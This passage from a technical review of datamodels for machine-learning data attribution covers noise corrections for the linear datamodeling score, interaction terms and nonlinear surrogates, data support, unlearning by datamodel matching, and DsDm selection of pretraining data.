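where ρ is the correlation with the true averages F(S) and ρ_R is the correlation that one would measure with R networks per subset. Testing on more subsets does not remove this effect. The formula holds exactly for Pearson correlations, and Vary and colleagues convert between Pearson and Spearman with a formula that assumes the predictions and outputs are jointly normal. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of networks, this assumption led to average discrepancies below 0.006.

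They estimated λ for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, for the language model BERT on QNLI (a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question), and for the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (a collection of Wikipedia text). The CIFAR-10 estimate used 12,000 networks, 40 for each of 300 subsets, and the other two used 8,000 each. The table gives the median λ over targets. The other rows follow from that median and the formula. A perfect predictor is one that gives F(S) exactly.

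| | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median noise-to-signal ratio λ | 3.43 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Share of single-network variance due to training randomness | 77% | 16% | 28% |
| Correlation of a perfect predictor, R = 1 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Correlation of a perfect predictor, R = 5 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

For a typical CIFAR-10 image, then, the choice of seed changes the margin more than the choice of which 25,000 images to train on. The datasets probably differ partly because the CIFAR-10 networks start from random parameters, while BERT and GPT-2 are fine-tuned from pretrained ones. The WikiText-2 ratio also leaves out part of the training randomness. All the subsets in that experiment share the same seeds, and Vary and colleagues subtract any effect that a seed has on all subsets alike, since it can't affect a correlation across subsets. That effect could still make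 the members of an ensemble disagree.

The ratios make it easier to compare scores across datasets. TRAK's LDS is 0.271 on CIFAR-10 and 0.416 on QNLI, both with five networks per subset. Dividing these scores by the last row of the table gives roughly 0.35 and 0.42, so about half of the original gap is due to noisier retraining on CIFAR-10. This estimate is approximate because it applies a Pearson formula with a median λ to an average of Spearman correlations.

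The same arithmetic helps to reconcile the results for CIFAR-10 datamodels. For datamodels fitted to 100,000 networks, Ilyas and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of only 0.320, calculated for each test image and then averaged. The pooled correlation, for datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks, is 0.99. The lower figure compares predictions with single networks, for which even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.48, so the correlation with the average margin is probably around 0.67. The higher figure must partly reflect differences between images, because with 100 networks per subset, even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.983 for an image with the median λ. A datamodel's accuracy for a single image is therefore good, but far from the near-perfect fit that the pooled correlation suggests.

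### Correcting for the noise

Training more networks per subset reduces the noise, but it leaves fewer subsets for the same total number of training runs. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise and subtract it instead, which takes as few as two networks per subset:

1. For each subset, compute the variance among its networks' outputs, and average these variances over subsets to estimate σ_ε².
2. Compute the variance of the subset averages and subtract σ_ε²/R, which leaves an estimate of σ_F².
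3. Recompute the correlation with this smaller variance in the denominator.

Suppose that R = 2, that the variance within subsets is 3.43, and that the two-network averages have a variance of 2.715 across subsets. Averaging two networks halves the within-subset variance to 1.715, so the signal variance is 2.715 − 1.715 = 1. If the measured correlation is 0.30, the corrected one is 0.30 × √2.715 ≈ 0.49.

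According to the paper's error bounds, halving the error takes about eight times as many training runs with plain averaging and about four times as many with the correction. On CIFAR-10, correcting with two networks per subset left much less bias than averaging 20 networks without a correction. Researchers who want to compare new results with published ones can also add the noise back, using the estimated λ to calculate what five networks per subset would have given. Across the three datasets, this was as accurate as training five networks per subset and took 2 to 5 times fewer training runs.

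Testing on few subsets creates a separate bias. The expected sample Spearman correlation for M subsets is ρ + 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1), where ρ here is the true Spearman correlation and τ is Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs of subsets the predictions put in the right order. For weak correlations in normal data, τ is about two-thirds of ρ, so the score is on average too low by a fraction of about 1/(M + 1), or 20% with four subsets and 1% with 100. On CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues found that the corrected score was as accurate with 32 subsets as the ordinary score with 96.

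The experiments scored gradient-based methods rather than fitted datamodels, but the noise formula applies to any fixed set of predictions. Neither correction improves the predictions, so a datamodel fitted to too few networks will still score lower because of errors in its weights.

### Averages and spread

All these comparisons test predictions of the average margin, except those in *MAGIC*, which hold the seeds fixed and test predictions of how one specific model would change. Averaging 20 or 100 networks reduces the effect of variation between them, and the noise correction removes what remains. The evidence supports using datamodels to predict how the average margin responds to a change in the training data, but it provides little information about how much individual networks would vary around that average.

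The training examples that strongly affect a model's mean output can be quite different from those that strongly affect its variance across training runs. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one training point whose removal shifted the mean the most, and another whose removal shifted it only modestly but made outputs vary far more between runs. They also searched MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, for training examples with a large effect on the variance and a small effect on the mean. Retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

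High correlations don't guarantee that a datamodel predicts the right amount of variation from changes in the data. The lasso shrinks the weights, so predicted margins may vary less from subset to subset than the true averages do, and neither the Pearson correlation nor the LDS would reveal the difference. Checking this requires comparing the variance of the predictions with σ_F², which the method of Vary and colleagues can estimate from two networks per subset.

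## Theory and controlled tests of when a weighted sum is enough

A linear datamodel gives each training example a fixed effect, whatever else is in the training set. Ilyas and colleagues had little reason to expect this to work for neural networks, and they list why it works as an open problem. Later research has worked out exactly what a linear fit captures and tested such fits on tasks where the effect of some training data depends heavily on the rest of the training set.

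### Interaction terms

As in the retraining tests, let F(w) be the average output over many networks trained on the subset w. Any function of subsets can be written as

F(w) = c₀ + Σ cᵢwᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖwᵢwⱼwₖ + …

with terms up to the product of all n variables. Heidari and colleagues give a short proof that this expansion is exact and unique. It has one coefficient for each of the 2ⁿ subsets, and F has one value for each.

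The coefficients come from adding and subtracting outputs. For two examples, c₁₂ is the output with both, minus the output with only the first, minus the output with only the second, plus the output with neither. c₁₂ is zero when adding one example has the same effect with or without the other.

A linear datamodel has only the constant and the single-example terms. If F also has higher-order terms, the regression adjusts the weights to approximate them as closely as possible, so the fitted weights generally differ from the cᵢ.

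### Two pairs worked by hand

Suppose that a target depends on just two training examples. They are redundant if either one is enough, so that F = w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂. They are complementary if the model needs both, so that F = w₁w₂. Let each example be present with probability α, independently of the other. The product can be rewritten as

w₁w₂ = αw₁ + αw₂ − α² + (w₁ − α)(w₂ − α)

The last term is uncorrelated with w₁ and with w₂, so no weighted sum can predict any of it. Dropping it gives the best linear fits:

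- redundant: α² + (1 − α)w₁ + (1 − α)w₂
- complementary: −α² + αw₁ + αw₂

At α = 0.5, they predict the following:

| Examples present | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant, actual | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant, fitted | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Complementary, actual | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Complementary, fitted | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Every weight is 0.5 in both cases, and only the constants differ. A reader therefore can't tell from the weights alone whether two examples are interchangeable or useful only together.

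Other values of α do separate them. The next table gives each example's weight and the share of the variance of F that the best linear fit does not explain.

| α | Redundant: weight | Redundant: share missed | Complementary: weight | Complementary: share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 5% | 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% | 0.9 | 5% |

The redundant pair is the earlier case of two near-duplicate images, whose weights shrink as α grows. The complementary pair's weights grow with α. At α = 0.9, an example's partner is usually present, so adding the example nearly always helps. Removing both examples from the full training set lowers F by 1 in either case, but at α = 0.9 the weights predict a drop of 0.2 for the redundant pair and 1.8 for the complementary one.

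Heidari and colleagues generalise this comparison with a curve that plots the average effect of adding one unit of training data against the probability α that each other unit is present. The curve slopes down for the redundant pair, up for the complementary pair, and is flat when there are no interactions. It can also be flat when interactions cancel. If F = w₁w₂ − w₁w₃, the first example helps when only the second is present and hurts when only the third is, so its average effect is zero at every α.

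### What the best weights equal in general

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, extend this reasoning to any number of examples. They assume that each example enters the subset independently with probability α, and they replace each wᵢ with the centred variable

zᵢ = (wᵢ − α)/√(α(1 − α))

which has mean 0 and variance 1. For a set A of examples, let z_A be the product of their centred variables and f_A its coefficient when F is written as a sum of such products. Products for different sets are uncorrelated, so the variance of F is simply the sum of f_A² over all non-empty sets. This leads to two results about the best linear fit with unlimited data:

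- The weight θᵢ equals f_{i}/√(α(1 − α)), which is the average difference between F with example i and F without it, over random choices of the other examples.
- The mean squared error is the sum of f_A² over all sets of two or more examples.

A datamodel's weight is an average leave-one-out effect. It can differ a lot from the usual leave-one-out effect, which compares the full training set with the same set minus one example. For each example in the redundant pair, the usual effect is zero, while the weight at α = 0.5 is 0.5.

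The analysis also extends the lasso's shrinkage of 2λ at α = 0.5 to any α. In general, the lasso shrinks each weight by λ/(2α(1 − α)), which is about 5.6λ at α = 0.1, so the same λ sets more weights to zero when the subsets are small.

Independent sampling differs slightly from the fixed-size sampling that Ilyas and colleagues used, because the subset size varies. This variation determines the common shift in the weights, but only weakly for CIFAR-10. At α = 0.5, the size has a standard deviation of about 112 images around a mean of 25,000, or less than half a percent.

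Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, start from the full training set instead and treat F as a smooth function of the weights on the data. Ignoring third-order terms and the curvature of F in each single weight, their formula is

θᵢ ≈ (slope of F in wᵢ at the full set) − (1 − α) × (sum of example i's pair interactions)

An influence function estimates the slope. For the complementary pair, the slope is 1 and the interaction is 1, which gives 1 − (1 − α) = α, as before. For the redundant pair, the slope is 0 and the interaction is −1, which gives 1 − α. Influence functions and datamodel weights should therefore agree when interactions are negligible. Zhang and colleagues checked this on a logistic regression with 455 training examples from a breast cancer dataset. They fitted a linear surrogate to 1,000 subsets of 430 examples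 each. Its weights had a correlation of 0.98 with the results of retraining without each example, and influence functions had a correlation of 0.97. Logistic regression is much simpler than a neural network, so this confirms the formula in a favourable case.

### Estimating the missed part without fitting

The second result of Saunshi and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how much a linear datamodel must miss before anyone fits one. The method compares networks trained on overlapping subsets:

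1. Draw a random subset w. Then build a second subset w′ by going through the examples one at a time. With probability ρ, copy the example's status from w; otherwise, decide afresh whether to include it, with probability α.
2. Train on both subsets and multiply the two outputs.
3. Average this product over many pairs of subsets to get h(ρ), and repeat for a few values of ρ.

Let B_k be the sum of f_A² over all sets of k examples. Then

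h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

Terms for larger sets fade faster as ρ falls, because a product of k variables stays correlated only if all k examples keep their status. Fitting a low-degree polynomial to h gives B₀, the squared mean of F, and B₁, the part that a linear fit captures. A linear fit misses the remainder, h(1) − B₀ − B₁. The number of networks this method needs for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the number of training examples, whereas an ordinary regression may need more as weights are added.

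For the redundant pair at α = 0.5, h(ρ) = 0.5625 + 0.125ρ + 0.0625ρ². The missed part is 0.0625, which matches the direct calculation.

Saunshi and colleagues tried this on a pool of 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images with α = 0.5. For each value of ρ, they drew 600 pairs of subsets and trained ten networks on every subset, for a total of 12,000 networks per value. The missed part was less than 10% of h(1) for almost half of 1,000 test images, and they concluded that a good linear fit exists for the majority.

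This measure makes the fit look better than it is, because h(1) includes B₀. For the redundant pair, a linear datamodel misses a third of the variation between subsets, but the ratio is only about 8% (a missed part of 0.0625 over an h(1) of 0.75), which would count as a good fit. The complementary pair has the same missed part and the same variance, but its ratio is 25%, only because its mean is lower. Dividing the missed part by the variance, h(1) − B₀, would avoid this.

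The choice of denominator may also partly explain why Saunshi and colleagues report a much worse linear fit for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero. B₀ is also close to zero for those images, so the ratio would be higher for them even if a linear fit missed the same share of the variance for every image.

They offer a tentative explanation for why linear datamodels work. Two networks trained on large random subsets should behave similarly on a test image, so h(ρ) should be close to h(1) even for small ρ. They prove that the share of h(1) a linear datamodel misses is at most (1 − h(ρ)/h(1))/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0, however, this bound only means that a function that hardly varies is easy to approximate, and it doesn't explain why the remaining variation should be additive.

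### Thresholds, and the choice of margin

Saunshi and colleagues also ask when the weights in a group add up to the effect of removing the whole group. Their main counterexample is a threshold. Suppose that a model classifies the target correctly if at least five of nine related training images are present. An image changes the result only when exactly four of the other eight are present. At α = 0.9 the probability of this is about 0.0046, which is each image's weight. Removing five of the nine from the full set takes F from 1 to 0, but their weights add up to only 0.023. For thresholds at half the group and α above 0.5, Saunshi and colleagues show that the ratio of the group's effect to the sum of the individual effects grows exponentially with the number of images removed.

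Fitting the margin instead of the probability can remove such problems. Suppose there are two classes and two helpful images, and that the margin is −2 with neither image, 2 with one and 6 with both. Each image adds exactly 4, so a weighted sum fits the margin perfectly. The corresponding probabilities are 0.12, 0.88 and 0.998, so once one image is present, the other adds little to the probability. Saunshi and colleagues prove more generally that if the probability is a sigmoid of the number of related images present, the log-odds are exactly linear in that number. Because the proof assumes the sigmoid, it shows how the margin could be close to linear but not that real networks behave this way.

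### A reasoning task with built-in interactions

Heidari and colleagues designed a task in which training groups are both redundant and complementary. A small transformer learns to apply three shifts in a row to a starting number, wrapping around after 30. For example, starting at 2, the shifts +4, +7 and +3 lead to 6, 13 and 16. Each shift has its own symbol, and the model must learn what each symbol does from examples.

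The main version has 24 optional training groups and ten chains of three shifts each. In each chain, one shift appears in data that every model trains on. The other two appear only in optional groups, with three interchangeable groups for each shift. A model can therefore answer only if its training set includes at least one of the three groups for each of these two shifts.

Heidari and colleagues included each group with probability 0.5 and trained a transformer from scratch on each resulting subset. For each chain, they recorded the log-probability of the correct final answer, averaged over the 31 starting numbers. They gave every method the same 512 or 1,024 subsets, with a fifth reserved for validation, and tested the predictions on 256 others. There are about 16.8 million possible subsets, so even 1,024 is only 0.0061% of them.

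The harmonic analysis gives a rough estimate of how well a linear fit could do here. This estimate treats the outcome as 1 if both trios have at least one group present and 0 otherwise. Each trio has one with probability 7/8, so both do with probability 49/64, and the variance is 0.179. Adding a group changes the outcome only if the other two in its trio are absent and the other trio has a group present, so its weight is 1/4 × 7/8 = 0.219. The six weights explain a variance of 6 × 0.25 × 0.219² = 0.072, or 40% of the total. No weighted sum could predict the other 60%. Adding all the pair terms would reduce the unexplained share to 19%.

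The measured errors are of the same order. In the table, the prediction error is the squared error divided by the variance, so always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1. The last column shows the typical error, in log-probability, when predicting the effect of removing all three groups that teach a shift.

| Datamodel | Prediction error, 512 subsets | Prediction error, 1,024 subsets | Error for removing a trio |
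|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Quadratic | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Cubic | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Sparse cubic | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Tensor network, sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor network, chain | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

A cubic polynomial in 24 variables has 2,324 terms besides the constant, but there are only about 820 subsets to fit them, which helps explain why it barely improves on the quadratic. The tensor networks instead restrict how the terms combine. The sum-of-products version adds a few products, each with one factor of the form a + bwᵢ for every group. For example, (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)(1 − w₃), which is 1 when a whole trio is missing, is a single product but expands to eight terms. Four products can represent the all-or-nothing outcome for one chain exactly, including its six-way interaction, and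 they need only 192 numbers for 24 groups. The chain version of the tensor network multiplies a row of small matrices, one per group, whose entries depend on whether the group is present.

With 1,024 subsets, the chain version's error was 89% lower than the linear datamodel's. Both tensor networks did better with 512 subsets than any other method in the table did with 1,024.

The result depends on whether the task suits the method. A third tensor network, arranged as a tree, had an error of 0.766, worse than the linear fit, so flexibility alone does not explain the improvement. The chain version also needs the groups to be put in order, and one of the two orders it could choose from was based on knowledge of which groups teach which shift. The sum-of-products version needs no order and did almost as well.

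Redundancy also makes the linear datamodel worse at predicting the effect of removing a single group. Removing one group from the full set changes nothing, because two others supply the same examples and the training data includes only one copy of each. The linear datamodel's typical error for these removals was 1.18, compared with 0.56 for a formula that used only the number of groups present.

Better prediction did not reliably lead to better choices of data. Heidari and colleagues fitted each method to 1,024 subsets, then used it to choose the best set of three groups for each chain. The chain-shaped tensor network and the linear datamodel each picked a set that covered both shifts in eight cases out of ten. The kernel and both cubic polynomials did so in all ten. A linear datamodel can rank the useful groups near the top even when its predicted values are far off.

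### Fine-tuning and other less artificial tasks

Heidari and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on documents about five sport–music associations. Each association has two optional groups of documents, one about sport and one about music, for ten groups in total. They trained on 88 different subsets and measured the share of variance (R²) that each datamodel explained on subsets held out from the fit. The linear datamodel reached an R² of 0.579, a single sum-of-products tensor network reached 0.668, and an average of several such networks reached 0.734.

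A weighted sum therefore captures most of the variance that the best method captures here. The improvement from 0.579 to 0.668 removes about a fifth of the unexplained variance, compared with 89% in the reasoning task. This improvement is also less certain, because the 15 data splits used for these averages all reuse the same fine-tuned models, and the standard deviation across splits was 0.084 for the tensor network. A quadratic datamodel, which has a term for every pair of groups, scored 0.565, no better than the linear one.

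The effects can become more or less additive during training. In another experiment, Heidari and colleagues split arithmetic exercises into eight groups by length and trained on all 256 subsets with three seeds. At one point in training, the best weighted sum left about 66% of the variance in accuracy across subsets unexplained, but by the end it left only 22%. Two halves of the longest exercises were complementary around the time the model learned to solve them and redundant at the end.

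### Kernel surrogates

The kernel approach assumes that similar subsets lead to similar outcomes. To predict the outcome for a new subset, it adds up one contribution from each subset already measured:

g(w) = Σⱼ aⱼ exp(−γ dⱼ)

Here dⱼ is the number of groups on which the new subset and measured subset j differ, and γ controls how quickly subset j's contribution shrinks as dⱼ grows. The coefficients aⱼ come from a penalised regression. With enough measured subsets, this form can match any function of subsets, including one with interactions of every order.

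Zhang and colleagues used it for task attribution, where the units are whole tasks or blocks of data. They avoid most of the retraining by estimating each outcome from the gradients of a single starting model, an approximation with an average relative error between 0.4% and 2.4% in their four settings. They scored each surrogate by the rank correlation between its predictions and actual outcomes across subsets:

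| Setting | Units | Subsets used for fitting | Linear | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97, small transformer | 25 blocks of equations | 40 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Quadratic formula modulo 97, small transformer | 25 blocks of equations | 40 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Film review sentiment, Qwen3-8B | 50 examples for the prompt | 80 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Coin-flip puzzles, Qwen3-8B | 50 examples for the prompt | 80 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
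| Simulated robot arm | 10 tasks | 40 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The kernel has a higher average in every setting, but only its gain on coin flips is clearly larger than the spread over five runs. For addition, the kernel's standard deviation was 0.12, as large as its gain. The two Qwen3-8B settings involve no training, because their subsets are examples placed in a prompt.

The differences in prediction error are larger. Zhang and colleagues report a residual error of 4.4 for the linear surrogate and 1.0 for the kernel on CIFAR-10 classifiers. On modular arithmetic, the errors were 4.6 and 1.5. For the robot arm they were only 0.2 and 0.1, so there was little error for the kernel to reduce.

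They also looked at what makes the linear fit fail. On the quadratic task, ordinary training made the loss curve more and more sharply, and the linear surrogate's rank correlation eventually fell to 0.01. With two training methods that favour flatter solutions, the correlation stayed roughly constant. These results fit their formula only loosely, because the formula concerns the curvature of the outcome in the data weights, while the experiment measured the curvature of the loss in the network's parameters.

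A rank correlation that uses only one score per unit, as the standard LDS does, can hide the advantage of a nonlinear surrogate. Heidari and colleagues give the example of four groups in two redundant pairs, where a model needs one group from each pair. By symmetry, all four groups get the same score, so all six two-group subsets have the same total, even though four succeed and two fail. The surrogate's direct predictions could perfectly separate the subsets that succeed from those that fail.

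### Why image classifiers look more linear

On CIFAR-10, summed weights predicted the effects of removing chosen images with a correlation of 0.96. This is compatible with a 67% error on the reasoning task because random subsets change what the model can learn by different amounts in the two cases.

In the reasoning task, a random half of the groups excludes all of any given trio one time in eight, and the model then lacks a skill entirely. In CIFAR-10, a random half of the images nearly always includes close to half of any large set of similar images. Suppose k similar images in the training subset raise the margin by log(1 + k), so each additional image helps less. With three similar images in the full training set and α = 0.5, the best weighted sum leaves about 5% of the variance unexplained. With 100, k is usually between about 40 and 60, where log(1 + k) is almost linear, and the best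 weighted sum leaves about 0.5% unexplained.

The fit is still only local. Removing all 100 images from the full set lowers the margin by log(101) ≈ 4.6, while the weights predict a drop of about 2.

Even when an output depends on many small effects, it must also respond smoothly to their total for a weighted sum to fit well. If the output were 1 whenever more than half of a large group of training examples was present and 0 otherwise, the best weighted sum at α = 0.5 would miss about 36% of the variance, however large the group. This is another reason to fit margins rather than correctness.

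How the data is divided also matters. Heidari and colleagues deliberately put identical lessons into separate groups. Treating each trio as a single unit would remove the redundancy and leave only the need for both shifts.

*ProxySPEX* (2025), which fits surrogates with a limited number of interaction terms, found both kinds of interaction in image classification. It found redundancy between very similar CIFAR-10 training images and complementary effects between images of different classes. In the retraining tests, the estimated correlation of 0.67 for a typical test image would leave more than half of the variance in its average margin unexplained. Some of that variance is due to error in the estimated weights and some may be due to interactions, but the correlation alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

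Those interactions would be hard to fit one by one. CIFAR-10 has 1.25 billion pairs of training images, and the largest pool at α = 0.5 has 300,000 networks. Heidari and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem, with each prompt containing four of 500 candidate examples. A given pair appears in about one prompt in 20,000, and they fitted their surrogates to at most 800 prompts. Their best nonlinear surrogates had errors only 7% to 10% lower than the linear one's.

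## Other quantities computed from a fitted datamodel

The retraining tests mostly compare a datamodel's predictions with the quantity it was built to predict, the average margin. Researchers also want other quantities, such as how many training images a prediction depends on, or which documents to train a language model on. There are three ways to get one:

1. Refit the regression on a different output. The retrained networks stay the same, and only the column of recorded outputs changes. In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) fit a separate datamodel to the logit of each class, which gives a predicted score for every class instead of a single margin.
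2. Transform the predicted output. For example, the sigmoid turns a predicted margin into a probability, and the sign of the margin predicts whether the network will be right.
3. Query the old datamodel with new inputs. The weights stay the same, but w now describes a training set unlike those used in the fit. It could be the full set without 100 chosen images, or one of the random weightings that Jain and Bates use.

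An application can combine these quantities. The result is more trustworthy the closer it is to what the regression estimated. A new measure is close if it is still an average of the recorded output and the training sets it concerns resemble the random subsets used in the fit.

### Why averages carry over and other quantities may not

A least-squares fit estimates the average output over training runs, and its weights depend linearly on the recorded outputs. So if several targets share a pool of networks, a regression on the average of their margins gives exactly the average of their weight vectors. The lasso follows this rule only approximately, because it may set a training example's weight to zero for one target and not for another.

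Probabilities, accuracies, entropies and variances depend nonlinearly on the margin, so their average across networks generally differs from their value at the average margin. For example, if two networks trained on the same data have margins of 3 and −1 in a two-class problem, a perfect datamodel predicts the average, 1.

| Quantity | Computed from the average margin | Actual value for the two networks |
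|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 1 | 1 |
| Average probability of the true class | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 50% |
| Average entropy (bits) | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Variance of the margin | 0 | 4 |

Only the first row agrees, because the others also depend on how much the networks differ from each other. If margins follow a normal distribution across training runs, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of networks that are right is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ = 1, that share is 98% for σ = 0.5 and 69% for σ = 2.

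Refitting avoids this limitation in principle, since a regression can estimate the average of anything the networks' outputs determine. To predict accuracy, one could fit a datamodel to correctness. To predict the variance of the margin, one could fit one datamodel to the margin and another to its square, then subtract the square of the first prediction from the second prediction.

In practice, refitting can be the worse choice. Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted to margins predicted which networks would classify an image correctly better than datamodels fitted to correctness itself, although that comparison only tests ranking. The variance is hard to estimate for a different reason, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose an image has an average margin of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. The average squared margin is then 65 and the squared average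 is 64. If the predicted average is 1% too high, its square is 65.3, and the estimated variance is negative.

### Data support: how few removals flip a prediction

Ilyas and colleagues define the data support of a target as the smallest set of training examples whose removal causes misclassification on average, meaning that the average margin falls below zero. Finding it exactly would mean retraining without every possible set. A linear datamodel makes the search easy, because the k images whose removal should lower the margin most are simply the k with the highest weights. For each target, the algorithm is:

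1. Rank the training images by weight.
2. For k = 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280, remove the top k images, train 20 networks on the rest, and average their margins on the target.
3. Fit a piecewise-linear curve to these averages, constrained never to rise, and find the k at which it crosses zero.
4. Increase that k by 20% and report the result.

They ran this on 300 random CIFAR-10 test images and checked the answers by retraining. Removing the number of images from step 3 caused misclassification for only 67% of the targets. This is unsurprising because the average margin should be about zero at that point, so small errors determine whether a target is misclassified. Removing the extra 20% as well raised the figure to 92%.

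About half of the 300 images had an estimated data support of 250 or fewer training images, or 0.5% of the training set, though the paper's introduction gives the number as under 200. For a fifth of the 300, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough to flip the prediction. These estimates are upper bounds, because a successful check shows that removing a particular set flips the prediction, but a smaller set might also do it.

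The same search with other ways of ranking images gave much looser bounds. The best alternative needed more than 600 removals to flip a fifth of the targets, and its estimates passed the retraining check for only 60% of the images.

Data support is close to the measure the datamodel was fitted to predict, since it concerns an average margin and involves small removals. It differs mainly in that the removed images are not random, a case the earlier removal tests had already covered. The search uses the datamodel only to order the images, and the retrained networks determine how many must be removed.

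Ilyas and colleagues also tried an estimate that needs no further retraining. It counts how many of the highest weights must be added together before their sum exceeds the target's average margin. This estimate depends on the size of the weights as well as their order, and it correlated highly with the estimates from retraining. The common shift in the weights has little effect here because few training examples are removed.

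Ilyas and colleagues note that a negative average margin does not guarantee that most networks are wrong, since a few very negative margins could pull the average below zero. But if the margins are roughly normal across training runs, as their checks suggest, the average is also the median, so a negative average does mean that most networks are wrong, and the two definitions agree.

In a variant of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept the highest-weight images but gave them the label of the target's strongest wrong class. For half of the targets, 35 wrong labels were enough to flip the prediction. They used the datamodel only to choose which images to relabel, and measured the effect by retraining. The datamodel could not have predicted this number because it has no input for a changed label.

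### Unlearning by datamodel matching

The goal of machine unlearning is to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples, called the forget set. This might be needed when someone asks for their personal data to be deleted. Retraining without the forget set works but takes a lot of compute. Methods that use less compute often fine-tune the model to do worse on the forget set, but it is hard to know when to stop. A retrained model might still classify many images in the forget set correctly because it learned from similar ones, so making the error as high as possible goes too far.

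Georgiev and colleagues use datamodels to supply the missing targets:

1. Train 20,000 networks on random halves of the training set, and fit a datamodel to each class logit for each image of interest.
2. For image x, take the logits of the model that is to forget the data, and subtract the summed weights of the forget set: predicted logit = current logit − Σ θᵢ, with the sum running over the forget set.
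3. Fine-tune the model until its logits match the predictions, using the forget set and a sample of the remaining training images.

Suppose a model gives an image logits of 4.0 for "dog" and 1.0 for "cat", and the weights of the forget set add up to 1.5 for "dog" and −0.5 for "cat". Subtracting these sums gives targets of 2.5 and 1.5, so the margin should fall from 3 to 1 and the model should still classify the image as a dog. The calculation does not use the datamodel's constant because it starts from the logits of a real network.

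To test this, Georgiev and colleagues compared 100 unlearned networks with 100 networks retrained without the forget set. For each image, they measured the difference between the two distributions of margins with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. They used nine forget sets from CIFAR-10 and three from a subset of ImageNet, a larger image dataset. Some of the forget sets were random, and others consisted of similar images.

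Datamodel matching came close to full retraining and beat all the earlier fine-tuning methods that Georgiev and colleagues tested, several of which often did worse than leaving the model unchanged. Fine-tuning towards the true outputs of retrained networks took less than 5% of the compute of full retraining, and datamodel predictions worked nearly as well as the true outputs. The match to full retraining was weakest for some of the training images that were meant to be kept. They suspect that fine-tuning undoes some of the overfitting to those images.

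The 5% figure excludes the compute used to estimate the datamodels. Training 20,000 networks on half the data takes about as much compute as 10,000 full training runs, so retraining would take far less compute if there were only one unlearning request. Georgiev and colleagues treat the estimation as a one-time computation, spread over all later requests. They also found that 1,000 networks are enough for effective unlearning, and that weights from TRAK, which take about a thousandth of the compute, still outperform the earlier methods.

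Increasing the number of networks from 1,000 to 40,000 kept raising the linear datamodeling score (LDS), but unlearning quality levelled off. The proposed explanation is that the LDS tests predictions on random halves of the data, whereas unlearning requires predicting the effect of removing small, often non-random sets of examples. If so, a higher score on this standard benchmark need not mean better results on a different task.

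Multiplying all the weights by about 0.9 improved unlearning slightly, and the best factor was similar for different forget sets. A factor below 1 is surprising because the lasso already shrinks the weights. A possible reason is that an image matters more in a random half of the data than in the full set, where more of its near-duplicates are present. A rank correlation could not have revealed that the weights were too large, because it does not depend on their overall scale.

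The predicted quantity is close to the fitted one, since it is a logit after a small removal and the regression used logits. The test compares distributions of margins, but it does not show that datamodels can predict a distribution of outputs, because the spread comes from the 100 networks that the method starts with. For a given image, the datamodel subtracts the same numbers from every network's logits, which shifts the outputs without changing how much each logit varies between seeds. The good results suggest that removing a small forget set mostly shifts the distribution without changing its width much.

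### Choosing training data for a target task

*DsDm* uses datamodels to choose pretraining data for language models from about 217 million slices of web text, each 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) long. For each example of a target task, a datamodel predicts the trained model's loss from which slices were in the training set. Averaging these datamodels gives a datamodel for the average loss on the task. The method then selects the k slices with the lowest average weights, since including a slice with a low weight should reduce the loss.

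Retraining on random subsets would take far too much compute at this scale, so the weights come from TRAK, applied to four models with 125 million parameters each. The selection uses only the order of the weights. All candidate training sets have the same size, so adding the same constant to every weight would not change the selection.

*DsDm* first tested data selection on four target tasks: reading comprehension (SQuAD), quiz questions (Jeopardy), completing passages (LAMBADA), and simple algorithm problems. On each one, a 125-million-parameter model trained on the selected data did about as well as a model trained on random data with ten times the compute. Two standard methods, which choose text that resembles the target task, did not consistently beat random selection. Some of the text *DsDm* selected looked like nonsense to a human reader. For SQuAD, the slices with the worst predicted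 effect often contained questions and answers, but training on them gave worse results than training on random data.

A second set of experiments selected data for SQuAD, Jeopardy and LAMBADA together, then tested larger models on 15 other benchmarks. The table shows the average of the published accuracies in each category of three benchmarks. The last column shows results for a larger model trained with twice the compute.

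| Category | Selected data, 1.3B parameters | Random data, 1.3B parameters | Random data, 1.8B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.4% | 54.8% | 56.4% |
| Language understanding | 60.5% | 61.2% | 63.1% |
| Reading comprehension | 33.0% | 27.1% | 29.3% |
| Symbolic problems | 9.4% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| World knowledge | 34.3% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
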